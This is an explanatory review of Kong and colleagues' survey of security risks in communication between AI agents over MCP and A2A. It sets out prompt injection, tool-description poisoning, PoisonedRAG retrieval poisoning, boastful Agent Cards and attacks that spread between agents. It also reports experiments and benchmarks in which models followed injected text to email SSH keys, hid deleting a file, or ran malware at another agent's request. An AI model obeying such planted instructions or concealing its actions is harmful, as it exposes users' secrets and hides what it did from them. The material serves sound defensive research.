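# Kong et al.'s 2025 survey of security risks in communication between AI agents

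## What is the survey, and what does it count as agent communication?

An AI agent is a language model connected to memory and tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as write text. Agents increasingly search other companies' databases, run other people's software and pass jobs to other agents. Since late 2024, several organisations have published protocols for these exchanges, which define the message formats and steps that programs use to find and communicate with each other. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 so that agents could find each other and hand over tasks. An agent that reads messages from strangers and can spend its owner's money is an attractive target for attackers, and a body of research on securing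 these exchanges developed within months of the protocols' release.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is an early overview of research on security risks in communication between AI agents. Kong and colleagues define "agent communication", classify it by who is communicating, list attacks and possible defences for each type, and demonstrate their own attacks on MCP and A2A. The paper has four versions, the first from June 2025 and the fourth from 27 November 2025. The full text from July 2025 lists seventeen authors. Seven of them, including the first author, Dezhang Kong, and the corresponding author, Meng Han, were affiliated with Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. The others worked at other Chinese universities, the financial technology company Ant Group, Purdue University in the United States and King Saud University in Saudi Arabia.

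The framework in the July 2025 text consists only of three classes of communication. Version 4 keeps these classes and crosses them with three layers, making a grid of nine cells. The list of authors also grew to 19.

### Why an agent can do more damage than a chatbot

In the July 2025 text, Kong and colleagues divide an agent into five modules. A perception module takes in the agent's surroundings. A self-driving car does this with cameras or radar, while a coding agent may only need to read files. A memory module keeps instructions and past results in external storage so that they last beyond one conversation. The language model reasons and plans by breaking a task into steps, choosing a plan and revising it when something goes wrong. A tool module gives it access to other software, and an action module turns its decisions into operations and collects the feedback, after which the cycle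 repeats.

Kong and colleagues compare agents with bare language models on seven measures. Agents do better on six, including autonomy, tool use and resistance to making things up. The exception is security. They argue that a bare model can only produce text, so even an illegal or abusive output has a limited effect on the world. This somewhat understates the risk, since people do sometimes follow a chatbot's bad advice. An agent under an attacker's influence can operate machines, corrupt databases or bring down a system. The survey adds that when agents collaborate, small deviations that are each harmless can add up over many steps to an unacceptable result.

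Besides being able to act, an agent reads far more than a chatbot does. Web pages, files and tool results all reach the model as text, and the agent's memory can carry a bad input into later tasks.

Kong and colleagues argue that agents need to communicate because they are becoming specialists while users still give vague, broad orders such as "plan a cross-border travel", so somebody has to split up the order and find the specialists. They also claim, without a citation, that every extra step in using a product raises the rate at which users leave by 10 to 20 per cent. The premise about specialists is open to question, because one general agent with enough tools could plan the same trip alone. Nearly all of its traffic would then go to tools rather than to other agents. The security problem would remain, but more of it would involve MCP.

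### One request through MCP

The official Model Context Protocol specification defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user runs, such as a desktop assistant. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server offers an ability or data, such as weather forecasts, and may run on the user's machine or on the internet.

Suppose a traveller asks the assistant what the weather in Beijing will be on Friday.

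1. The client obtains the weather server's list of tools, each with a description in ordinary language and the arguments it takes.
2. The host puts those descriptions in front of the language model, together with the traveller's question.
3. The model picks the forecast tool and fills in the arguments, here a city and a date.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs it and returns the forecast.
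5. The host adds the forecast to the model's context, and the model either answers the traveller or makes another call.

In 2025, a compulsory handshake came before the five steps. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, the handshake opened a session that later messages belonged to. Under the 2026 revision, each request stands alone and carries its own version number and list of capabilities. The five steps remain, and they still have the same weak point, which is that the model reads text written by whoever runs the server, first in the tool description and again in the result.

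Kong and colleagues describe the same three roles but say that the server "serves as a centralized registry" of tool specifications, prompts and workflow templates. This is wrong, or at best badly worded. In the official Model Context Protocol architecture, servers operate independently, each with a narrow job, and no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. The June 2025 edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), already has independent servers and one client for each, so the design did not change after the survey came out. The phrase may mean only that a server keeps a list of its own tools. The host is the closest thing MCP has to a central component, since it gathers the context from all the clients, enforces the security policy and asks the user for consent.

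This mistake matters in a security survey. A central registry would give an operator one place to guard, and the operator could vet every tool there before any agent saw it. Independent servers each have their own owner, so the host has to decide how far to trust each one.

### One request through A2A

A2A begins with the Agent Card, which an agent publishes to describe itself. According to the A2A Protocol specification of May 2025, the card gives the agent's identity, abilities, skills, address and authentication requirements.

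Suppose the traveller's agent needs a hotel room. It must first find an agent that can book one, a step called agent discovery. Typically it fetches the hotel agent's card from a fixed path on the hotel's website, though it may also use a registry or a preconfigured address. It reads the skills on the card and sends a message asking for two nights. The hotel agent then opens a task, which has an identifier and a state. According to Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, a task starts as submitted and then becomes working. It may pause for more input or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the hotel agent needs a passport number, the task pauses, and the traveller's agent replies under the same identifier. The hotel agent returns the result, here a booking confirmation, as what the protocol calls an artifact. For a long job, the traveller's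 agent can check back at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or provide a web address where the hotel agent can send notifications.

The hotel agent is opaque to its caller, the traveller's agent, throughout. Ghumare explains that the caller receives a card, a task identifier and a sequence of states, but never the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. MCP covers an agent's use of a tool, while A2A covers the handing of work from one agent to another. The hotel agent may call several MCP servers to make the booking, and those calls would be hidden from the traveller's agent. This opacity lets competing companies cooperate without showing each other their systems, but it also means the caller chooses its partner based on a description the partner wrote.

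### The definition and its two conditions

Kong and colleagues define agent communication as everything an agent exchanges with other parties, through standardised protocols, while it completes a task and returns the result to the user. They reduce this to two conditions. The exchange must stem from a user's task, even if the agent received its instructions from another agent, and at least one of the parties must be an agent.

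Kong et al. give three examples of what does not count as agent communication: two databases synchronising while no user's task is in progress, a user looking something up in a database before writing instructions for an agent, and one tool calling another, such as a calculator program using a library.

The definition mentions standardised protocols, but the two conditions that serve as the working test do not. Requiring such protocols would exclude much of what Kong and colleagues discuss, such as a web page with hidden instructions or a poisoned document in a company's files.

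The second condition alone rules out all three excluded cases, because no agent is a party to any of those exchanges. But it draws an awkward boundary. If an attacker corrupts the library behind the calculator, the corruption happens outside agent communication and enters it only when the false result reaches the agent. A defender who watched only the exchanges that count as agent communication would see the harm arrive but not where it came from.

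The first condition has held up less well, because by 2026 people were running agents that start work without a fresh request. An agent with a standing order to watch air fares and buy below a certain price clearly meets the condition, since every purchase traces back to that order. An agent that another program starts at midnight meets it if "user" is read broadly, as in A2A Protocol's *Key Concepts in A2A*, where the user may be a human or an automated service. The hard case is an agent with access to somebody's mail and calendar that decides, without being asked, that a meeting needs moving and writes to another agent to arrange it. If switching the agent on counts as the original instruction, the condition excludes nothing. If it doesn't count, the message falls outside the definition even though it carries the same risks as one the user had asked for.

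The same difficulty is more serious for compromised agents, meaning agents that an attacker has taken over or that were malicious from the start. Kong and colleagues devote much of their survey to these agents. An agent built to flood others with requests does not serve a user's task in any ordinary sense, so a strict reading of the first condition would exclude part of what the survey covers. For security purposes, it seems better to drop that condition and keep the second.

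### Three classes, and later three layers

The survey classifies agent communication by whether the agent is communicating with a user, another agent, or the environment, which includes tools, databases and any other outside resource. Kong and colleagues illustrate these classes with a seven-step example of handling a request to plan a trip to Beijing.

| Step | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
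| 1 | The user asks an agent for a travel plan | User and agent |
| 2 | The agent looks up the weather in Beijing online | Agent and environment |
| 3 | It splits the job into parts such as sights, tickets and a hotel | Agent and agent |
| 4 | It finds suitable agents on the internet and assigns the parts | Agent and agent |
| 5 | The agent in charge of sights searches its database or travel blogs | Agent and environment |
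| 6 | The other agents return their results | Agent and agent |
| 7 | The first agent gives the user the finished plan | User and agent |

The July 2025 text also calls the classes "stages" and speaks of a lifecycle, but as the table makes plain they do not follow one another in time. An agent may go to the environment before it contacts any other agent, and again afterwards. (Step 3 is an odd fit as well, since at that point the agent is still planning on its own.)

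The case for sorting attacks by counterparty is that different counterparties bring different dangers. For instance, no one can control what a user will type, a problem that has little in common with a false entry in a directory of agents. Within the classes that involve users and the environment, Kong and colleagues also separate attacks on the agent from attacks by a compromised agent on the user or environment. The scheme is easy to apply, and developers can use it to identify which part of a system to examine. It works less well for attacks that cross from one class to another. A hostile travel blog at step 5 could corrupt the results at step 6 and the user's plan at step 7, and whether to file the attack under its origin or its victim is then a matter of taste.

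Version 4's three layers help identify which kind of defence could catch the attack. On their project page, Kong and colleagues call them data transmission, interaction protocols and semantic interpretation. Roughly, the lowest layer covers whether messages travel intact and in private. The middle layer covers whether the parties follow the agreed steps and are who they claim to be, and the top layer covers how the model interprets a message. Every cell of their grid has risks and defences, but protocols such as MCP and A2A appear only in the middle layer.

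The Beijing trip can illustrate a risk at each layer, though these examples do not come from Kong and colleagues' grid. At the data transmission layer, someone on the same network could read the traveller's passport number on its way to the hotel agent. Ordinary encryption prevents this. At the interaction protocol layer, a fraudster could publish an Agent Card in the name of a well-known hotel chain. A signed card might help here, but encryption would not, because it would only protect the message on its way to the wrong party. At the semantic interpretation layer, a travel blog could include a sentence telling the model to recommend one hotel over all others. The text arrives unaltered from the site the agent meant to visit, and the harm comes entirely from how the model reads it. Many of the attacks specific to language models occur in this top layer, where encryption and proof of identity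 are of little use.

### Was it the first?

In the July 2025 text, Kong and colleagues claim to be the first to define agent communication. That claim is too broad, because computer scientists were studying communication among software agents well before language models. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013) already surveys an established research community, though it concedes that the community had stayed small and had limited influence. One of its examples is banks settling a trade. An ordinary protocol fixes the messages and leaves the banks to interpret them. The agent researchers wanted to encode the meaning too, so that a certain message would count as discharging one bank's commitment to another. Version 4's top layer covers similar ground. Kong and colleagues set the older work aside because its agents had "completely different cores" from those built on language models.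 This is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks but less so for a definition, so the claim should be limited to agents built on language models.

On the project page, Kong and colleagues also claim to have written the first comprehensive survey of agent communication security. They support this with a table in the July 2025 text that compares their work with 22 other surveys, most of them from 2025. The table includes surveys that cover agents built on language models and also cover either communication or security. They know of none that treats all three systematically. Each survey has a relevance score, from 4 for a study of personal assistants to 8 for six works on communication protocols or on MCP. Kong and colleagues say that the scores are subjective and were not calculated by any method. Only their own survey has a tick in every column, which is unsurprising because they chose the columns.

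Some of the scores are odd. One of the 22 surveys is about the security of the "Internet of Agents" and discusses MCP, A2A and two other protocols, so it appears to cover all three themes. The table also lists it as fully covering risks and defences in two of the three classes. Yet it scores 6, lower than several surveys of protocols that have no tick for security.

The closest earlier survey of protocols is Yang and colleagues' *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols*, published in April 2025. It also separates an agent's communication with resources from collaboration among agents, so two of Kong and colleagues' three classes were already in use. It compares protocols on security, scalability and speed, as qualities a developer might weigh when choosing one. Kong and colleagues fault it for leaving out several protocols and for not analysing threats. The second criticism is more justified, because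 a comparison of security features does not explain how an attack would proceed.

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, by Ferrag and colleagues, is a closer rival to Kong and colleagues' survey. Both first appeared in June 2025, and both cover threats ranging from malicious inputs to weaknesses in the protocols that link agents to tools and to each other. Ferrag and colleagues group threats by the kind of attack, while Kong and colleagues group them by the party the agent is communicating with. Neither team could have built on the other's work, and which survey was posted first matters little. Kong and colleagues have a stronger case on coverage. Their survey includes the user's side of the exchange as well as tools and other agents, and it describes more than a dozen protocols, several of which Yang and colleagues had left out.

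## How can users, documents and tools turn an agent to an attacker's ends?

A language model receives all its input as a single stream of text, including the developer's rules, the user's request, web pages and the results of tool calls. It has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are information. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker gets text into this stream that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. A conventional program can safely store a customer's letter that contains instructions, because the program's own instructions are in its code, but an agent that reads the letter may act on it.

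Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this problem data-control ambiguity in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, a review of 247 papers on agent security. Prompt injection appears as a threat in 142 of the papers, far more than any other attack, though Ling and colleagues caution that such counts show how often researchers discuss an attack, not how dangerous it is.

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions and indirect when they arrive through a document, web page or tool. In the July 2025 text of their survey, Kong and colleagues classify both kinds under user-agent interaction, in a part about malicious users attacking benign agents. Indirect injection doesn't belong there, because the user is innocent and usually the victim, and the injected text comes in through the environment. A developer who used the classification as a checklist might screen what users type but not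 retrieved pages, although the survey's list of defences does include checks on outside sources.

Kong et al. also describe jailbreaks as a more aggressive form of prompt injection. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its safety training forbids, for example through role-play, disguised wording or a request spread over several turns. The attacker is typically the user. Someone who injects instructions into another person's agent often wants it to do something ordinary, such as read a file or send an email. Agents routinely do these things for legitimate reasons, so training a model to refuse dangerous content offers little protection.

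### Pictures, sound and bait puzzles

If an agent accepts images, an attacker can put instructions in a picture as writing, where a filter that only checks typed text will miss them. Attackers can also alter pixels too slightly for a person to notice, in a pattern tuned to make the model comply with a harmful request. Similarly, an altered recording can make speech-recognition software register a command that no listener would hear, and an imitation of the owner's voice may get past a voice check.

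Kong and colleagues suggest resizing or compressing images and resampling audio, because these changes often destroy finely tuned attack patterns. Text in an image survives these changes, so they also suggest extracting it and running it through the ordinary text filter.

An attack called OverThink tries to raise an agent's computing costs. The attacker plants decoy puzzles, such as Sudokus, in text the model will read. The model reasons through them at length, then gives an apparently correct answer to the user's real question. The user notices at most a delay, while the operator pays for the extra computation. A cap on reasoning limits the loss even if nobody detects the attack, but it also cuts short legitimate reasoning on hard problems.

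### Poisoned memories and documents

An agent with long-term memory writes notes about past tasks and retrieves those that resemble the current one. In a memory injection attack, the attacker talks the agent into writing a harmful note. The conversation leads the agent through intermediate reasoning steps that connect a likely future request with the action the attacker wants. When another user makes that request, the agent retrieves the note and follows it. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory store, but the attack works only if several users share the agent's memory.

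Agents also look things up in document collections, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The best-known attack on it is *PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants texts that must meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** the system must pick the text out of the collection. It turns the question Q and every text T into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, scores each pair as Sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g are the two encoders, and passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model.
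- **Generation:** the text must lead the model to the false answer when the model reads it.

A planted text must score well enough to be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer. These aims can conflict, because a text identical to the question would score very well but supply no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts. They ask GPT-4 to write a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and test whether a model that reads it gives that answer. They then put the question in front of the passage. This method requires no access to the retrieval system or the model under attack.

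The attack planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97 per cent of 100 test questions. The rate was 69 per cent when the planted texts contained only the passage, without the question in front, and 3 per cent when they contained only the question. The models date from 2023 and earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

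The set-up also favoured the attacker. Zou and colleagues planted five false texts per question and the system retrieved five, so nearly all the retrieved texts were usually false. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. That is easier to arrange for an obscure question than for one that many pages answer.

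Poisoned retrieval would remain a problem even if models could separate instructions from data perfectly, because the planted passages contain only false statements, not instructions. A model that treats them purely as information will still repeat them.

### Where attacks enter a tool call

Kong and colleagues divide a tool call into five steps, each of which gives an attacker an opening.

1. **Reading the descriptions.** Tool poisoning enters here, as instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description.
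2. **Choosing a tool.** An attacker can pad a description with keywords or exaggerate what the tool does, so that the model prefers it to an honest competitor.
3. **Filling in the arguments.** An instruction from a poisoned description can take effect here, for instance by changing the recipient of an email.
4. **Running the tool.** If the tool's own code is malicious, it does its damage now, whatever the model intended.
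5. **Using the result.** The model reads the output and may pass it to another tool. A planted record that one tool retrieves can thus become a command that another tool executes.

A poisoned tool can do harm without running. Its description is in the model's context from the first step and can instruct the model to misuse a legitimate tool, so running the poisoned tool in an isolated environment doesn't prevent the attack.

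### The four experiments on MCP

Kong and colleagues tested four attacks on MCP using Anthropic's Claude models and report that all four succeeded. They don't give the number of trials or the success rate for any attack, and they tested no defences. Some of the experiments are also stronger evidence than others.

The **malicious code execution** test used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the official MCP server for handling files. The user asked for a change to the terminal's start-up file that would give outsiders access to a command line without a password, and neither the model nor its host blocked this dangerous request. Nobody deceived the agent, and a user with the same access could have edited the file by hand.

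The retrieval-agent deception experiment tested Claude Opus 4. An attacker publishes a document about MCP that contains a hidden instruction to collect the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep access keys, and send those relating to OpenAI to a Slack channel. The user adds the document to a searchable collection, asks Claude to look up MCP there, and tells it to "perform any returned actions". Claude followed the hidden instruction. The experiment shows every step from a public document to a stolen key, but because the user had approved the attacker's instructions in advance, it doesn't show what Opus 4 would have done if the user had only asked for information.

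The **tool poisoning** attack used Claude Sonnet 4 with the file server and a Gmail server. Kong and colleagues altered the file-reading tool's description to instruct the model to read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and email them to the attacker without mentioning it. When the user called the tool, the attacker received the keys. This is the only one of the four attacks that tests tool poisoning alone, since the user's request was ordinary and the tools' code was not malicious. The attacker would still have to get the victim to install the altered server.

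Kong and colleagues tested command injection with Claude Sonnet 4 and a tool for running terminal commands. They added code to the tool that deleted a file whenever it ran. This was ordinary malicious software, since any program that called the tool would have lost the file. Only hiding the deletion depended on the model. Claude would normally list the remaining files, which might have exposed the loss, but it didn't after Kong and colleagues added a line to the tool's description telling it not to.

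### How often tool poisoning works

These demonstrations don't give success rates, but later benchmarks do. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each of its 1,348 test cases pairs a harmless request with a poisoned tool description. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average, and 72.8 per cent against OpenAI's o1-mini. When attacks failed, it was mostly because the model ignored the planted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused more often than any other model, but still in under 3 per cent of cases.

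The wording of an attack strongly affected its success. Wang and colleagues found that an effective malicious tool description includes when to act, what to do and why this is supposedly necessary. When they moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, success fell to almost zero, probably because those attacks didn't specify when to act. Altering an argument of a tool call the user wanted worked best, with a success rate of 46.7 per cent, plausibly because the agent still appears to be doing its job.

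Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. For example, turning on the reasoning mode of the small model Qwen3-8b raised the attacks' success rate from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent. Newer results don't support this as a general rule. In July 2026, for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models, each in 12 set-ups, nearly all of them popular frameworks for building agents. Overall, 22.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded, but the rate varied enormously between models.

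| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company invested in alignment. The Claude results also make Kong and colleagues' third experiment out of date, because the Sonnet line has improved a lot since version 4. Even so, in four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed its instructions anyway.

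The two benchmarks count success differently. Wang and colleagues recorded the tool call that the model produced without running it. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tools and monitored a server that stood in for the attacker's. They confirmed that the planted secret reached this server in 255 of 2,113 successful attacks. This count probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 other cases the agent sent its call to a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded it in the test. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

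### Detecting an attack or limiting its damage

Filtering, rating sources and scanning tool descriptions are meant to detect attacks, while comparing several sources and restricting tools limit what an undetected attack can do.

**Filtering** checks text on its way into or out of the model, for instance with a classifier trained on known attacks or a test for unnatural wording. Zou and colleagues found the wording test inadequate against PoisonedRAG, whose passages are fluent prose. A related defence rewrites the input before the model reads it, but in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), Singh and Mittal found that the same rewriting defence can help with one model and backfire with another. Filters can also stop legitimate work. In 68 of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs with Claude Fable 5, the provider's content filter intervened and the model returned nothing usable, so the user's harmless task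 failed too.

**Rating sources** means admitting only approved sites, or labelling each retrieved text with its origin and a risk score. An approved list is strict but excludes much of the open web. Labels are more flexible, but Ling and colleagues point out that many such schemes still depend on the model to treat sources differently, and that the distinction can be lost when a tool paraphrases a text.

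Programs such as MCP-Scan inspect tool descriptions for suspicious content, and MCP-Scan can also monitor MCP traffic while the agent works. Shaikh and Montaruli tested this approach with a simple pattern-matching scanner, which caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly rejected 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. MCP-Scan also uses a language model, so it may do better. But *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes an attack, ShareLock, that splits its instructions among several descriptions, each of which might look harmless on its own. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined checked descriptions. They sent four vendors five reports about this, and the vendors rejected them all.

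*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that current defences, including detection, target specific attacks and work poorly against attackers who adapt.

RobustRAG works by **comparing several sources**. It has the model answer from each retrieved document separately, then builds the final answer from what the documents have in common. One false document then has little influence, even if nobody has identified it as false. The method needs most of the retrieved documents to be genuine, and PoisonedRAG breaks this condition when it fills most of the retrieved places with planted texts. RobustRAG should therefore work best where planting texts is difficult or the system consults many independent sources.

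**Restricting tools** means giving each tool only the access it needs, running it in isolation and asking the user to confirm risky actions. Shaikh and Montaruli's results suggest how much this could achieve, although the frameworks they tested blocked attacks by accident. With the framework AG2, only 4.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, because the models issued the malicious calls but AG2's tool-running code rarely completed them. With Pydantic AI, another framework, the rate was 16.6 per cent because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that impersonated a legitimate tool.

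Permissions have to be quite detailed to be useful. In Kong and colleagues' third experiment, the attack used only the assistant's existing permissions to read files and send email. A rule that kept the file tool out of the key folder would have stopped it. A confirmation screen showing the unfamiliar address might also have stopped it, if the user had read it. Ling and colleagues consider control over an agent's use of its tools almost universally necessary once the agent can act on the outside world, but they say many frameworks don't yet offer detailed enough permissions.

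This seems a better foundation than detection, because it still works after the model has been fooled. Its effect on usefulness and cost is harder to judge. Among the papers Ling and colleagues reviewed, 129 report how often attacks succeed, but only 22 report how useful the agent remains, and 7 report cost. Memory is also poorly protected. A harmful note can sit unused for weeks, and Ling and colleagues found little work on recording where stored items came from or removing them once their source proves untrustworthy.

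## What risks arise when agents deal with other agents?

Kong and colleagues' July 2025 version of the survey sorts 11 agent-to-agent protocols by agent discovery, which is how an agent finds another to do part of a job. They chose this criterion because they found that the protocols differ little in how they assign and complete tasks afterwards.

| How agents find each other | Protocols |
|---|---|
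| Through a central server | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), AGNTCY's Agent Connect Protocol, AgentUnion's Agent Communication Protocol |
| Peer to peer | Agent Network Protocol (ANP), Agent Communication Network, LOKA |
| Both | A2A, LMOS |
| Not specified | Agora, AITP, LangChain's Agent Protocol |

With IBM's ACP, a client queries an agent server for the available agents and their capabilities, then calls one of them. If a job needs several agents, a router agent splits it up, distributes the parts and combines the answers. ANP does not use such a server. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, publishes its description at a standard web address, and can prove cryptographically that the identifier is its own, without a central authority. A2A works with or without a registry.

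The groups overlap more than the table shows. ANP agents can also submit their descriptions to search services, so ANP seems to belong in the same group as A2A.

The main advantage of a central server is that it can search for agents by ability. It can answer a request for "an agent that books hotels in Beijing", while a peer-to-peer client usually needs to know which agent it is looking for. Kong and colleagues add that a central server can stop a task that is making no progress. But an attacker who takes over that one server can affect every agent it manages.

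The claim about stopping tasks holds only if the server stays involved after the agents have found each other, as IBM's router agent does. A directory that just returns an address has no more control over the task than a peer would. Sorting protocols by how agents find each other is therefore a poor guide to which of them can stop a runaway task.

### Twelve risks and the evidence for them

Kong and colleagues list four risks for central servers, two for peer-to-peer communication and six for both. The support they offer varies a lot.

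| Risk | What happens | Support in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| **Central server** | | |
| False registrations | An attacker registers an imitation of a trusted agent, or enough junk agents to slow the server down | Inferred from missing entry rules in two protocols |
| Poisoned descriptions | An agent's description misstates its abilities or contains instructions to the client | Kong and colleagues' own experiment |
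| Task flooding | Long, demanding tasks exhaust the server | Analogy with older networks |
| Manipulated rankings | Keyword stuffing moves a malicious agent up the search results | Analogy with web search |
| **Peer to peer** | | |
| Endless loops | Agents pass the same failed work back and forth | A study of failed agent teams |
| Interception | Someone between two agents alters their messages | An experiment and two software flaws |
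| **Both** | | |
| Impersonation | An attacker poses as a trusted agent | A flaw in issuing web certificates, plus research on deceptive agents |
| Attack through a weaker agent | An attacker takes over a poorly protected agent to reach a better protected one | Experiments on spreading, plus an invented example |
| Agent bullying | Constant criticism makes an agent change its answers | Conjecture |
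| Leaks | Private data reaches agents that should not have it | Research on deliberate leaks, conjecture about accidental ones |
| Untraceable responsibility | Nobody can tell which agent caused a failure | Analogy with car accidents, plus the study of failed teams |
| Contagious blocking | A message ties up one agent after another | An experiment |

Kong and colleagues say they know of little research on attacks against central agent servers. They argue mainly by analogy with software-defined networking, where the central controller that directs a network's traffic is an attractive target. The analogy works well for flooding attacks, since any server has limited capacity. They also suggest that an attacker could manipulate rankings by exploiting the server's search algorithm if it leaked, though their own experiment on A2A suggests that the attacker may not need to know the algorithm.

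### The boastful Agent Card

In the fifth experiment, Kong and colleagues set up one honest agent and one malicious agent, and used a client from A2A's public code samples. They asked the client 20 times to book a flight from Beijing to Shanghai "using the most feature-rich agent", and it sometimes chose one agent and sometimes the other. They then rewrote the malicious agent's card, adding repeated claims that it had the richest features and an instruction to select it first. After that, the client always chose the malicious agent, which returned invented flights and a link to a fake payment page.

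They don't say how many requests they sent after the change, and their screenshot shows only a handful. They also don't say how the client divided its first 20 choices between the two agents. Suppose the client chose the malicious agent five times in a row after the change. If it had previously chosen each agent half the time, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 3 per cent. If it had already chosen the malicious agent three times out of four, the probability would be about 24 per cent.

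Kong et al. also don't name the model that made the choice. The request favoured the attack because it asked for the same quality that the card advertised. The card contained an instruction as well as this boast, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. A filter might catch the instruction, but the boast would probably be harder to catch because it looks much like ordinary advertising.

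The attack is still plausible, because the client had little information about the agents except what each one wrote about itself. It also doesn't depend on a central server, since a client that fetched the same card from the agent's own website would read the same text.

### Loops and interception

Kong and colleagues illustrate endless loops with two agents writing a chess program. One writes incorrect rules, the other spots the error and sends the work back, and the first makes a similar mistake. The survey cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that repeating steps and not recognising when a task is finished contribute significantly to the failure of agent teams. The study is good evidence that loops occur, but it doesn't show that they are specific to peer-to-peer systems.

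In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone between two agents intercepts their messages and reads or changes them. Kong and colleagues say agents that communicate peer-to-peer are vulnerable to this because their messages travel a long way, though messages to a central server may travel just as far.

Kong et al. also argue that encrypted channels have weaknesses, and cite two "vulnerabilities about W3C", the organisation that sets web standards. Both flaws are in SignXML, a Python library that implements a W3C standard for signing XML documents. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-48994 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, one flaw could let an attacker submit a signature made with a different type of key from the one the program was meant to accept. The other, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48995* (2025), could let an attacker reconstruct a valid authentication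 code by measuring how long a check takes. Both affected only programs that had turned off certificate validation and used a shared secret instead, and version 4.0.4 of the library is not vulnerable to either.

These flaws don't support the point because they concern signatures, not encryption, and they are in one library, not in the W3C standard or an agent protocol. A2A and ANP also describe their agents in JSON, not XML.

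The survey also cites a more relevant experiment by He and colleagues, who used a language model to intercept messages between agents and write malicious instructions that fitted the conversation. The experiment shows what an attacker could do from inside the channel, but not how easily they could get there if the agents used encryption properly.

### Attacks that spread from agent to agent

As an example of impersonation risk, Kong and colleagues cite a flaw in the email checks at SSL.com, a company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The flaw allowed attackers to obtain valid certificates for other people's domains. This flaw is more relevant than the SignXML flaws because a client that fetches a card from a hotel's website relies on such a certificate. The attacker would still have to redirect the client to a fake site.

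An attacker may not need to impersonate anyone if a trusted agent is easy to take over. In Kong and colleagues' example, a compromised weather agent issues a false warning of heavy rain, and a logistics agent cancels flights because of it. This can happen even if the logistics company's own security is excellent.

Malicious instructions can also spread from agent to agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which one altered image, given to a single agent, jailbroke more than a million others as agents passed it on. The attacker did not need access to the channels between agents, because each compromised agent sent the image through its normal connections.

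Contagious blocking spreads in a similar way but is meant to waste resources. In Zhou and colleagues' CORBA attack, instructions keep agents busy and spread through the network, whatever its layout. The instructions look harmless, so a filter for dangerous requests may miss them.

Agent bullying has the least support. Kong and colleagues suggest that a malicious agent could keep telling a travel agent that its plans are bad until it doubted its own work or got stuck in a loop, but they cite no test of this. Their claim that accidental leaks are harder to detect than theft is also a conjecture, though a reasonable one, because an agent that shares too much with a colleague may appear to be doing its job. On responsibility, they argue that a small error in the middle of a long chain can cause a large one at the end. Pan and colleagues found agents ignoring their assigned tasks and roles, but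 that finding doesn't show that investigators are unable to identify the culprit.

### Do models obey other agents more than users?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get agents to install malware that would give an attacker remote access to the computer. They delivered the command directly in the user's message, in hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or through a second agent that had read such a document.

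The widely repeated figure that 82 per cent of models obey malicious commands from a peer comes from the first version of their paper, which covers 17 models. A later version covers 18 models and gives higher rates for all three routes.

| Source of the command | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| User | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

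The later version counts a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once in as many as 18 attempts, since Lupinacci and colleagues tried each of six prompts up to three times. By this measure, only one model, a version of Llama 4, refused every direct request but obeyed another agent.

Across all models, the malware ran for about 74 per cent of direct prompts and 81 per cent of prompts sent through another agent. The difference was modest overall but large for the most cautious models. Claude 4 Opus ran the malware for two of the six direct prompts and five of the six sent through another agent. Claude 4 Sonnet went from one to four, and Llama 4 from none to four.

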